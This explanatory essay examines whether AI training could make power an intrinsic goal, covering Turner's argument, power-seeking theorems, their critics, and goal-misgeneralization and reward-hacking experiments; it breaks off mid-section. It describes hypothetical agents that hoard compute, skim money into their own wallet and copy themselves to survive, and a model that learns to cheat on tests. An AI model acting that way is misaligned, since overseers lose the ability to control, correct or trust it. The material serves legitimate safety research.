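# Intrinsic power-seeking: could AI come to value power for its own sake?

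## Turner's argument that training could make power an end in itself

Intrinsic power-seeking is the pursuit of power by an AI system that values power as an end, even when it does not help with the task. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, for example through money, computing resources, access rights or continued operation. On 19 November 2024, the AI researcher Alex Turner published a short post arguing that ordinary training could produce such a system. He reasoned that training strengthens whatever behavior completes tasks, and that completing tasks often involves gaining some power. Training may therefore strengthen the pursuit of power itself, along with the pursuit of whatever the power was for. Turner offered this as a forecast about AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, and reported no experiment to support it.

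Most earlier worry about power-seeking AI rested on a different argument, that power has instrumental value. Something has instrumental value when people want it as a means to something else, as they want a train ticket in order to travel. It has intrinsic value for a person who wants it as an end in itself, as many people want the company of their friends. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including power, and so would pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, credits the thesis to Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version for ideal agents in environments with certain symmetries. On this view, an AI built to cure a disease and an AI built to win at chess would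 both want more computers, and both would lose interest if computers stopped helping.

However, means can turn into ends. The philosopher John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, but people come to desire it for itself because they associate it with what it buys. He thought much the same of power and fame. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo distinguished AIs that pursue power for the sake of other goals from AIs that pursue it for its own sake, and noted that few people had explored the second possibility in depth. Turner added an account of how training might lead AIs to pursue power for its own sake.

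### How reward changes a network

His account starts from reinforcement learning, which is training that makes whatever produced rewarded behavior more likely to operate again. A neural network turns inputs into outputs by way of a very large number of adjustable weights. During training the network attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt with a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the family that Turner had in mind, the adjustment after each action is:

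Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation, a for the action the network took, and πθ(a | s) for the probability the network gave that action. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), is the direction to move the weights to make the action more probable. R is the reward and α is a small step size, and together they set how far the weights move.

Reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, which Turner has compared to a learning rate that varies between pieces of data. The update does not itself give the network the goal of getting reward. In a 2022 essay, Turner concluded that a trained agent need not pursue reward. He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins while it works, so the button press strengthens the circuits for recognizing trash and carrying it away.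 The robot may later learn exactly what the button does and still have no motive to seize it.

Turner has since given up part of that case. By 2025 he accepted that language models have already learned a concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward. The same must be true of the concepts of money, access and influence, which supports his argument about power. An agent that needs a password will very probably represent the password in some form while it tries to get it, and the training update can increase that representation's influence on its decisions.

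Turner developed this view into shard theory with Quintin Pope. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, describes human values as influences on decisions that particular situations activate. For example, a friend's smile sets off the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with that friend. *Shard Theory*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the same account to artificial networks, where reinforced circuits become more likely to fire again on similar inputs. A shard is one of these learned influences, and its subshards are the pieces of circuitry that make it up. A single network can contain many shards, most of them inactive at any moment.

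### The six premises

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to prepare its quarterly sales report. Each of Turner's six premises has a counterpart in that job.

1. People will set up AI systems to work on their own and to get tasks done dependably. The company wants the report every quarter without an employee watching each step.
2. This configuration will reinforce and generalize behaviors that complete tasks reliably. The developer trains the agent on thousands of office jobs and rewards it when a correct report arrives on time.
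3. Many tasks involve power-seeking. The sales figures sit in a database that the agent cannot open, and the calculations need a bigger machine than the one it starts with.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power. The agent asks the IT department for access rights, gets them, and reserves the bigger machine.
5. Training will repeatedly reinforce the AI for those actions. Every correct report brings a reward, and the update strengthens the circuits behind the access request along with the circuits that did the arithmetic.
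6. The reinforced circuits will prioritize gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit. Circuits that used to fetch what the report needed now favor access and computing time as such.

Turner concludes that the AI will seek power for itself when it can. For example, if a clerk emailed the agent a complete spreadsheet next quarter, the agent would no longer need the database for the job, but it would still ask for access and keep it.

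Turner has described the probability of this in two different ways. In the summary he posted on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, he gave both the sixth premise and the conclusion "a decent chance". In a copy of the full post, he wrote "likely" for both. A decent chance might be one in five, which a developer would still want to guard against, whereas "likely" means the developer should expect it.

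The first five premises are close to ordinary facts about training. Companies want agents that work unattended, and reinforcement learning strengthens successful behavior. Many tasks involve power-seeking if power is defined broadly enough that requesting a password counts. But if most of the power in an agent's training, under that definition, consists of passwords and rented processors that somebody agreed to hand over, then even an agent that came to value what it had been getting might value only modest, authorized gains rather than control over people.

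Nearly all the difficulty is in the sixth premise, where Turner infers why the agent acts from what it does. Three agents could all ask for the sales database during training for different reasons. The first asks for whatever its current job lacks. The second asks for the database whenever it sees a sales job, out of something like habit. The third values access rights and asks for any it can get. All three send the same request and finish the same report, so R is the same for all of them. They behave differently only once the clerk has e-mailed the spreadsheet. The first then asks for nothing, the second still requests the sales database, and the third tries to get the personnel files too. Turner is in effect predicting a particular case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with correct rewards competently pursues a different goal in new situations.

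Turner's 2022 essay begins to explain why training would favor the agent that values access, although he was writing about reward. He observed that if an agent trains on a wide range of tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, all of them might strengthen its thoughts about reward, while the circuits for any one task gain strength only from that task. This reasoning applies at least as well to power, since money and computing time help with almost everything an office agent does. But the rule "get whatever this job lacks" is just as general and wastes less. If the developer penalizes the agent for idle processors during training, that rule earns more reward. Without a penalty, training gives the agent no reason to be economical. So the sixth premise may depend on what developers choose to penalize.

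In the same essay, Turner rejected the inference from "training selects for X" to "the trained agent will pursue X", because evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures whose aim is genetic fitness. By that standard, an agent that values power is one of several possible results of a long history of reinforced power-seeking. It is fair to say that such an agent has "a decent chance" of emerging, but calling it "likely" requires a further reason. The closest thing to one in Turner's post is an analogy with flattery in chatbots. The essayist gwern, replying on LessWrong, doubted that an "intrinsic" drive of this sort differs from an instrumental one.

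### Two invented cases

Turner illustrated the conclusion with a story he labeled as made up, in a mild and a serious form. In the mild form, an agent with a weak power-seeking shard reserves extra computing time for experiments "just in case", and usually buys a little more than it needs. Trying to maximize revenue, it negotiates so aggressively that it ruins relationships with other businesses. When it earns money online for its user, it skims a small amount into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner regards this behavior as annoying and wasteful but not dangerous, and closer to a statistical bias than to a scheme. An observer could take any single decision, except the skimming, for an honest mistake. The ruined relationships are the strongest sign that the agent values power for its own sake, because an agent that wanted power for some later purpose would have looked after them.

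With a strong shard, the agent copies itself to another computing cluster in case something happens to its original weights. In its written reasoning, it explains that the present setup is vulnerable and that the best way to serve the user is to spend a small sum on running a distilled version of itself (a smaller model trained to imitate it) elsewhere. Turner comments that we would call this motivated reasoning in a human. The AI might even believe that it is basically on its overseer's side while it takes more and more power. This is a less clear example of power valued for its own sake than the mild case, because a backup could be useful to a user whose agent might go offline. It would become a clear example if the agent kept copying itself after the user had arranged a good backup.

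Neither case requires a long-term plot. A shard influences decisions when a situation activates it, so when spare capacity is available, the agent buys some. It does not have to plan these purchases together, although they add up. Nor does the agent need any ill will. Turner allows that it may care deeply about people, and in shard theory a shard that favors people's welfare can exist in the same network as one that favors spare computing power. Turner does not dismiss the more familiar fear of an AI that schemes toward a distant goal. In a footnote, he calls long-term goals reasonably likely in systems that people train to be autonomous.

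### The parallel with sycophancy

Turner suggested that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and echo their opinions, arises in the same way. People train chatbots to give answers that human raters approve of. Raters often approve of agreement, so a model that tries agreeing earns reward repeatedly, until the reinforced circuits favor echoing the user's beliefs as well as answering the question. In both arguments, many training tasks involve the behavior, and a model can easily stumble on it.

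Sycophancy is a good example of a tendency that training instills without anyone asking for it, and researchers can measure it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and counted how often the model chose that answer.

The analogy between sycophancy and power-seeking is looser than Turner's matching lists of premises suggest. Raters record approval, and a chatbot can raise it directly by agreeing with the user in almost any conversation, whereas the sales agent gets no reward for database access until it finishes the report. Sycophancy also exploits a mistake in the reward, because raters sometimes score a pleasing answer above an accurate one. The sales agent's training has no such mistake, since the company wanted it to get into the database. A chatbot may also echo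 its user out of habit, or as a means to approval. Even if Turner's hypothesis about where sycophancy comes from is right, sycophancy is not a confirmed case of a model valuing something as an end.

### Two predictions and a deadline

Turner drew two predictions from his hypothesis. He expects power to be a relatively easy goal to steer agents toward, just as today's chatbots are easier to steer toward sycophancy than away from it. He also expects agents to seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that do not seem to be part of a larger plan for gaining power. He applied both predictions to systems built within three years, by November 2027, so that no one could excuse a failure by saying it just hasn't happened yet. He conceded that the predictions are vague and that his hypothesis does not guarantee either one, but he would count their failure as at least some evidence against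 it.

Their success would be harder to interpret. To show that an agent is "easy to steer" toward power, researchers would need to apply the same amount of prompting or training toward power and toward another goal, such as thrift, and compare the results. Otherwise any agent that readily adopts whatever goal it is given would pass. Power-seeking without a plan would count against the idea that the agent is patiently scheming, but an agent that requests database access out of habit would show it too. A sharper test would offer an agent power that is useless for its task and that it can gain only by doing the task less well, then record whether the agent takes it.

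### Why Turner wanted to supervise a model's internal activity

Developers mostly supervise an AI by its results or by its visible methods. Outcome supervision rewards code that passes its tests, and process supervision rewards code that looks good to a reviewer. Neither can distinguish "gain power for myself" from "gain power temporarily to finish this task". With either motive, the AI politely asks for access, the IT department approves, and the sales report is correct. The rewards are therefore identical, and the update may strengthen either motive. Penalizing every gain in power would not help, because an agent that never asked for access would never finish the report. Turner was writing about aligning one AI with one user, and in that setting he wants the AI to gain power on the user's behalf.

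Reading the agent's written reasoning is not a reliable check on its motives either. In the story of the self-copying agent, the explanation is wrong and the agent may well believe it, so asking the agent to check its own motives could produce the same explanation again. Turner raised a similar worry that reading the transcript might activate a rater's own power-seeking subshards and compromise its judgment.

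He therefore favored what he called computational supervision, in which the reward depends on the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally. The developer of the sales agent would reward a request for access only when the activations fitted a temporary purpose tied to the task. Turner left the details for later. A month earlier, *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, had criticized developers for training networks mainly on inputs and outputs, without regard for the mechanisms inside. The paper's own method, which Turner's post does not mention, confines particular capabilities to chosen regions of a network.

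The 2025 work on sycophancy gives some reason to examine a model's internal activity as well as its behavior. Irpan and colleagues wanted models to ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong answer. They trained some models to give the same answer as they would without the cue. They trained others to reproduce the activations they would have without it, by penalizing the squared difference between the two sets of activations. Both methods produced similar reductions in sycophancy, but they changed the network differently in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Training on answers pushed the activations further apart, while training on activations barely improved the match between answers.

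Irpan and colleagues did not present this as computational supervision, and they did not study power. When they studied sycophancy, they could delete the user's opinion from the prompt and copy the resulting activations. But the sales agent's developer would first have to learn which activations go with "for the task" and which go with "for myself". The developer could not get those labels from training episodes in which both motives lead to the same request, and would need situations in which the motives lead to different actions.

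## Power as a means and power as an end: the theorems and the dispute

Before Turner argued that training could make power an end, he spent years trying to prove that it is useful as a means. No agent in those proofs values power for its own sake. But the proofs use an exact definition of power, which makes it possible to construct a choice where an agent that did would choose differently from one that seeks power only as a means.

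### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues worked with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The model consists of a finite set of states, like the squares of a board game, and actions that move the agent between them. A reward function R gives every state a number, which the agent collects on each visit. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. The optimal value V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can earn starting from state s.

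A state that is excellent for one goal may be useless for another, so they defined the power of a state as its average optimal value over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total remaining reward into an average per step, which stays finite however patient the agent is. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with more power.

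This definition assumes the agent always finds the best plan, so it can overstate the agent's power. Anybody can choose the winning lottery numbers, but few people would call that the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues offered a variant based on the best policy the agent knows.

In a simple example, an agent starts at a fork. Going left leads to outcome A, where it stays for good. Going right leads to another fork, where it chooses B or C and stays there. The agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up, and each outcome has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal two times in three. The agent's expected reward is 1/2 once it has gone left, the average of one draw, and 2/3 once it has gone right, the average of the better of two draws. These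 expected rewards are the POWER of the two positions.

Turner and colleagues used symmetry to get a result that did not depend on uniform rewards. Suppose the three rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.9. They can be assigned in three ways, and right is best in the two that put the 1 on B or C. More generally, swapping the rewards of A and B turns any reward function that favors left into one that favors right. So among all the rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favor right as favor left. This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper.

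One theorem holds for every discount rate. It says that an action tends to be optimal, compared with another, if the futures it opens up contain a relabeled copy of the futures the other opens up. Few environments are symmetrical enough to meet that condition. A further theorem applies to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, and it depends only on where the agent can end up. If one set of final outcomes is larger than another, most reward functions favor the larger set. This theorem covers the fork, and if the right branch led to ten outcomes instead of two, the single outcome on the left would be best only one time in eleven. The theorem also covers shutdown, if a single state with no exit represents being switched off. In Pac-Man, where death leads to a fixed "game over" screen, most reward functions favor staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the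 game's score.

Even so, optimal agents do not always move toward more power. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which one move leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a position with 2/3. The stronger position gives access to every ending that the weaker one does, and to more. Yet with uniform random rewards, moving there is optimal only one time in three, because it is a detour for most goals, so an agent that wants power only as a means will usually skip it.

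Real agents are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli looked for a weaker condition that would still produce a tendency toward power. They considered decision rules ranging from optimal to random choice, including rules that learn from interacting with an environment. Many of these rules are retargetable, which means roughly that changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, and retargetability is enough to produce the tendency. For example, suppose an imperfect agent reaches its favorite outcome 60 percent of the time and each of the other two 20 percent of the time. It goes right, toward B or C, 40 percent of the time if its favorite is A and 80 percent of the time if its favorite is B or C. Averaged over the three possible favorites, it still goes right two times in three.

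In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) drew a grim conclusion from these results. He wrote that an agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with ours.

### Counting goals and predicting agents

He dropped that view within two years. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (x-risk means existential risk), Turner (2024) described himself as something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, having written two papers on them, and regretted spending thousands of hours on the theorems. He has since added a warning to his old posts about the theorems, because those posts treat a reward function as the agent's goal.

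The mistake Turner meant is to reason that most possible AIs have some property, so training will probably produce an AI that has it. His essay gives a counterexample in which researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets nearly all the others wrong, so by the counting argument the network should fail on new problems. Such networks do learn to add, however. Turner allowed that counting the settings of a network's weights that produce each kind of behavior might rescue the argument, but nobody knows how to do that for future systems.

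The 2021 paper had already conceded some of this. It noted that some rearrangements of a reward function may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. It also stated that it had not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. It only conjectured that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around.

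Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that the theorems support the fear even less than these caveats suggest. He separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and a proof that agents tend to avoid shutdown does not establish it.

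His cleverest objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. The theorems then imply that most reward functions favor Dreamland. If this correctly predicts what agents would do, engineers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If it doesn't, because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep forever and being switched off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do. The fork example has the same weakness. If the modeler divides A into three rooms that differ only in how many sheep they contain, and gives each room its own random reward, left becomes the best choice three times in five, although only the list of states has changed.

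Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We could describe an agent with those values swapped, but that wouldn't make Thorstad any more likely to rob her. We would need to know how training forms values to judge whether an AI could easily have ended up with different ones, and the 2021 model doesn't include training. Turner later took much the same view, and both seem right on this point.

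Part of the original idea survives in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), which rebuilds it without the states and discounted rewards of reinforcement learning. In Tarsney's version, an agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and maximizes the expected utility of the final outcome. Its utility function is random, in a way that favors no outcome over any other. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

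How strongly a random agent favors the wider option depends on what "wider" means. If one option allows every lottery that another allows and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would run at least a small risk to get it. But if it contains only a relabeled copy of the other option's lotteries, Tarsney could prove only that the agent is at least as likely to choose it, and he found a counterexample to anything stronger. The fork is a case of this last kind, because going right means giving up A. Most real choices involve giving something up, and often no definition of this kind can rank the options. He therefore expects the results to be of limited use for prediction, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would give up very little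 by taking control because they could then bring about almost anything.

Tarsney's random utility function represents the uncertainty of an observer who knows nothing about what the agent wants, but a developer who has trained an agent on thousands of office jobs knows more.

### What the intrinsic argument needs instead

Turner's argument of November 2024 depends on the tasks developers train agents on, not on what most possible goals favor, so none of this settles whether it is right. The argument needs power to be useful in many of those tasks, so that reward often follows an action that gains power. A developer could check this by counting how many successful attempts at the training tasks involved gaining access, money or computing time. Turner's criticism of counting arguments, made eight months earlier, does not undercut the argument either, because he explicitly set aside AIs that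 people deliberately train to be autonomous, and the November argument is about those AIs.

The fork illustrates the difference between the two kinds of agent, here with invented numbers. Both agents know that the rewards are A = 1 and B = C = 0.9. An agent that values power only as a means goes left, because 1 is more than 0.9. An agent that also values power as an end adds 0.2 to the value of any position that leaves it with options. It values going right at 1.1, so it goes right and ends up with a reward of 0.9. Being able to choose between B and C gained it nothing, since they are worth the same.

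Training would put only weak pressure on the agent to lose such a bonus. Suppose the agent trains on a long series of forks with fresh uniform rewards. With the bonus of 0.2, it makes the wrong choice about one time in six, but only when the outcomes are close, so each mistake loses little reward. It earns about 0.735 on average, 2 percent less than the 0.75 earned by an agent that never errs. An agent that always turned right would lose 11 percent. This arithmetic does not explain how the bonus would arise. For that, Turner relies on his premise that the reinforced circuits come to favor power as such.

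Thorstad doubts that capable systems pick up stray goals to any serious degree. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. This is evidence that language models can recognize a monstrous plan when somebody describes one, but it is much weaker evidence about a small bias toward keeping spare options, which a model could act on every day without being asked such a question.

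Power could also become an end by a route other than rewarded tasks. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, studied Self-AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns partly by predicting its own actions. They reinterpreted one term in its objective as a drive for empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. An agent that looks only at reward may be indifferent between two regions with the same short-term reward, but Self-AIXI prefers the one where it has more control. This drive is part of the agent's design, so the result does not support Turner's claim that training on tasks would produce one. The work is purely theoretical and assumes unlimited computation. Under its assumptions, the agent's performance approaches that of an ideal reward-maximizer in the long run, so at a fork with A = 1 and B = C =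 0.9 it should eventually learn to go left.

### gwern's objection

gwern could not see what Turner had added to instrumental convergence. To gwern, the spare computing time that Turner's invented agent buys is ordinary prudence, like taking out insurance or adding checks to new code. Usually the precaution is wasted and sometimes it saves the day, and an agent that never took any would be no good for any purpose. Nor does it matter if the agent cannot say what the reserve is for. An agent that has to cope with all sorts of jobs from all sorts of users should be easy to steer toward power, and should gain some without a larger plan, so gwern thought that Turner's two predictions had already come true for reasons that have nothing to do with valuing power as an end.

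A small change to the fork makes the same point. A is still worth 1, but B and C each have an even chance of being worth 1.2 or 0.6, and the agent learns their values before choosing between them. Each is still worth 0.9 on average, but there is a three-in-four chance that at least one is worth 1.2. Going right is therefore worth 1.05 on average, more than A, so even an agent that doesn't value options for their own sake would go right.

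gwern's other point was about parts and wholes. Perhaps some subshards do "want" power and simply act on it. Every agent has parts that simply act. A muscle contracts when a nerve tells it to, without considering why, and nobody concludes that the person values contraction for its own sake. If the parts that seek power exist because seeking power is useful, then on gwern's view the drive is still instrumental.

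Turner does not generally answer comments on LessWrong, and his reply is known only from another commenter, who sent him part of the objection and paraphrased his response. According to the paraphrase, Turner said that gwern had it backwards. The whole agent wants power, and subshards are circuits rather than little agents with desires. The agent seeks power "just 'cuz", not because the circuits are carrying out a step in some broader plan that calls for it. Turner granted that his word "prioritize" might have confused people. gwern answered that he did not understand the reply.

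The reply answers the objection about muscles. Whether an agent values something as an end depends on how the whole agent chooses, so it doesn't matter that its circuits are as mindless as muscle fibers. But the reply doesn't answer the point about prudence, because a whole agent that buys spare computing time may simply be careful.

Another commenter proposed something in between, where the agent still seeks power as a means to other goals. But gaining power has worked so often that the agent leans toward it even where another approach would be better. This is close to the statistical bias that Turner saw in the mild version of his story.

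### Telling the two apart

These readings imply mostly the same behavior in practice, which is why the argument on LessWrong made no progress. They imply different behavior when the agent knows that the extra power is useless. In the table, A is always worth 1, and three imaginary agents face different versions of B and C.

| What the agent knows about B and C | Uses power only as a means | Adds 0.2 for having options | Goes right out of habit |
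|---|---|---|---|
| Each is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.6, and it will find out before choosing | right | right | right |
| Both are worth 0.9 | left | right | right |
| Both are worth 0.5 | left | left | right |

The top row is gwern's world, where prudence is enough to explain all the behavior. The bonus shows up only when the agent is certain about the payoffs, and telling it apart from a habit also requires making the agent give up more payoff to keep its options open. An experimenter could measure how much the agent values its options by lowering B and C step by step until it turns left, which the agent with the bonus does once they fall below 0.8.

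The agent with the hammer is harder to classify. In the middle row, it goes right if it overestimates what the options will bring. An experimenter could ask it to work out the payoffs before it moves. If it then goes left, its earlier choice was a mistake about means. If it gives the correct payoffs and still goes right, its bias is hard to distinguish from valuing options for their own sake, and the difference may not matter much to anyone who has to live with the agent.

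The power must be useless for the task, and it must also expire. Otherwise, an agent with a secret long-term goal would also take it in the hope of using it later, which would be classic instrumental convergence. Suppose the sales agent already has the complete spreadsheet, any database access it gains will lapse when it files the report, and asking for access will make the report late. If the agent understands all this and asks anyway, neither prudence nor a hidden plan explains the request. The request could still be a habit, so the experimenter would also have to offer the agent another kind of power, such as a spending account, on the same terms.

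## Training experiments in which a means became an end

In 2022, two groups of researchers found that some agents in simple video games kept collecting shields and keys they no longer had any use for. An agent that valued power as an end would keep collecting power in much the same way.

Training can produce an agent like this in two ways. The developer may reward only the finished task, and the agent may learn to pursue the means anyway. Or the developer may also give some reward for the means, in which case an agent that pursues the means is earning its reward. Turner's sixth premise, that circuits reinforced for gaining power come to favor power for the AI's own sake, can hold even if the reward is correct.

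### Shields and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a game called Monster Gridworld, which starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 board. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster runs into it. If the agent is carrying a shield, it loses no point, and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield earns nothing. The best policy is to collect shields while any monsters remain and apples once they are gone.

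Shah and colleagues trained some agents on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and others on games of 100 or 200 steps. For each length, they trained ten agents for at least 3 billion steps, set aside the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 games of 200 steps. In games this long, the agents often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on 25-step games then kept collecting shields and ended up with fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step games. Training on 100-step games removed this fault. Those agents had encountered boards without monsters during training, and on such boards they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

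These agents competently pursued the wrong goal in a new situation, which is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues define it by behavior and do not require the network to represent or desire the goal, so an agent that grabs shields out of habit counts as well as one that values them. The agents still collected some apples, and Shah and colleagues placed them between an agent that always prefers shields and one that prefers them only when monsters are around.

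Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar fault in Keys and Chests, a maze in which each key opens one chest and only opening a chest earns a reward. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful, and was then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. In the test mazes, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The delay lowered its return slightly, because later rewards count for less. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999 per step, a detour of 50 steps takes only about 5 percent off the value of the last chest.

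Occasionally the agent lost much more because it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which were displayed in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests. An agent that understood that keys were for opening chests probably wouldn't make this mistake. It seems more likely that the agent was attracted to anything key-shaped. Its network had no memory and chose each move from the current picture of the maze.

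Collecting keys was probably an easier rule for the agent to learn than opening chests, because in training it came across keys more often than it earned rewards, and keys and rewards went together. Langosco and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that an agent with limited experience or computing power can often earn more of the true reward by training on a proxy for that reward. By this reasoning, an office agent could come to value access and computing time for their own sake. However, keys all look alike, whereas passwords, budgets and rented processors do not, so an agent could come to value passwords but not budgets.

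Larger networks can show a similar fault. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples in which a computer asks the user for each of the two unknowns in a sum and then answers. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher tended to ask a needless question first ("What's 6?"). The sales agent's behavior is more like asking for information than picking up shields. But Gopher was imitating the examples in its prompt and had not been rewarded for asking.

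### How much variety removes the fault

In CoinRun, another game Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin after training, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built their own version of Keys and Chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. Only the mazes with many keys expose an agent that overvalues keys. They varied the share of these mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and ordinary training produced agents that overvalued keys until the share reached about one in ten. They also proved that training can leave such a fault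 in place when the mazes that reveal it are rare enough. If one maze in 1,000 reveals the fault, an agent that scores nothing in those mazes loses at most 0.1 percent of the highest possible return, so training that stops slightly short of perfect may never correct it.

Their remedy was to have a second program choose mazes where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. An agent that wastes time on spare keys has high regret in mazes full of keys, so the program picks more of those mazes until the agent unlearns the habit. The strongest version of the method makes small edits to high-regret mazes to produce more like them, and calculates the best possible return with an exact solver. It fixed the fault at every nonzero share of revealing mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, even one in 100,000. If training contained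 no revealing mazes, the method could help only when its edits created some.

The results depended heavily on the solver. A more realistic version instead estimated the best possible return from the highest return any agent had achieved in that maze during training. In Keys and Chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. Agents seldom opened many chests by luck in a maze with only three chests, so the highest recorded return was low and the program underestimated how badly the agent was doing.

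### Correct answers and bad reasons

Variety changes which actions earn reward, but an agent can also take the right action for a bad reason. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a language model could learn to cheat from honest answers alone. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest program fails the wrong test, so to pass every test the model has to cheat by writing a special rule for that case.

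The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, kept honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats using a second language model and their own inspection, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on the honest answers, along with the reasoning it had written before each one.

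On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. It cheated nearly as often as a model trained only on cheating answers, but a commenter objected that this comparison was misleading because that model had trained with the instruction still in its prompts. When Azarbal and colleagues left the instruction in place, training on honest answers made cheating rarer.

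The written reasoning probably explains the difference. Azarbal and colleagues found that the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning in half of the honest examples, said it intended to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 percent. In one example, the model noticed that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered a workaround, and then wrote a correct program. Training on such examples without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, which sometimes led it to cheat on new problems.

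The same 146 examples also made GPT-4o cheat more. They made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheat less, because those models had cheated a lot before training. But every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

So rewarding only correct answers can strengthen a bad tendency, but it is less clear whether it strengthened a bad motive here. The model was trained on the reasoning as well as the answers, so it was directly taught to write about passing tests. Azarbal and colleagues did not try training on the answers alone. Turner's argument about power also covers the hidden computation behind an action, but as one commenter pointed out, a training update favors the easiest way to produce the same output, which may not be the original computation.

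Turner regarded the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The result makes his sixth premise somewhat more plausible for agents that reason in writing. An agent that writes "I should get access to everything I can" and then delivers a good report might learn to write such sentences as well as good reports. But the bad reasoning in this experiment came from an instruction that the experimenters had deleted. Azarbal and colleagues thought their procedure was almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

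### When the reward includes the means

Developers sometimes reward a means on purpose, to speed up learning, and sometimes by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what happens when a reward mixes what a person wants with what merely leads to it. They wrote the mixture as:

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V\*

Here r is the true reward, which measures how good a state is in itself. V\* is the value of a state, which also includes the rewards an ideal agent would go on to earn from it, compared with that agent's long-run average. r̂ is the proxy reward the agent trains on. The constants c and k only rescale and shift r̂, and β, which is more than 0 and at most 1, measures how far value is confused with reward in the proxy.

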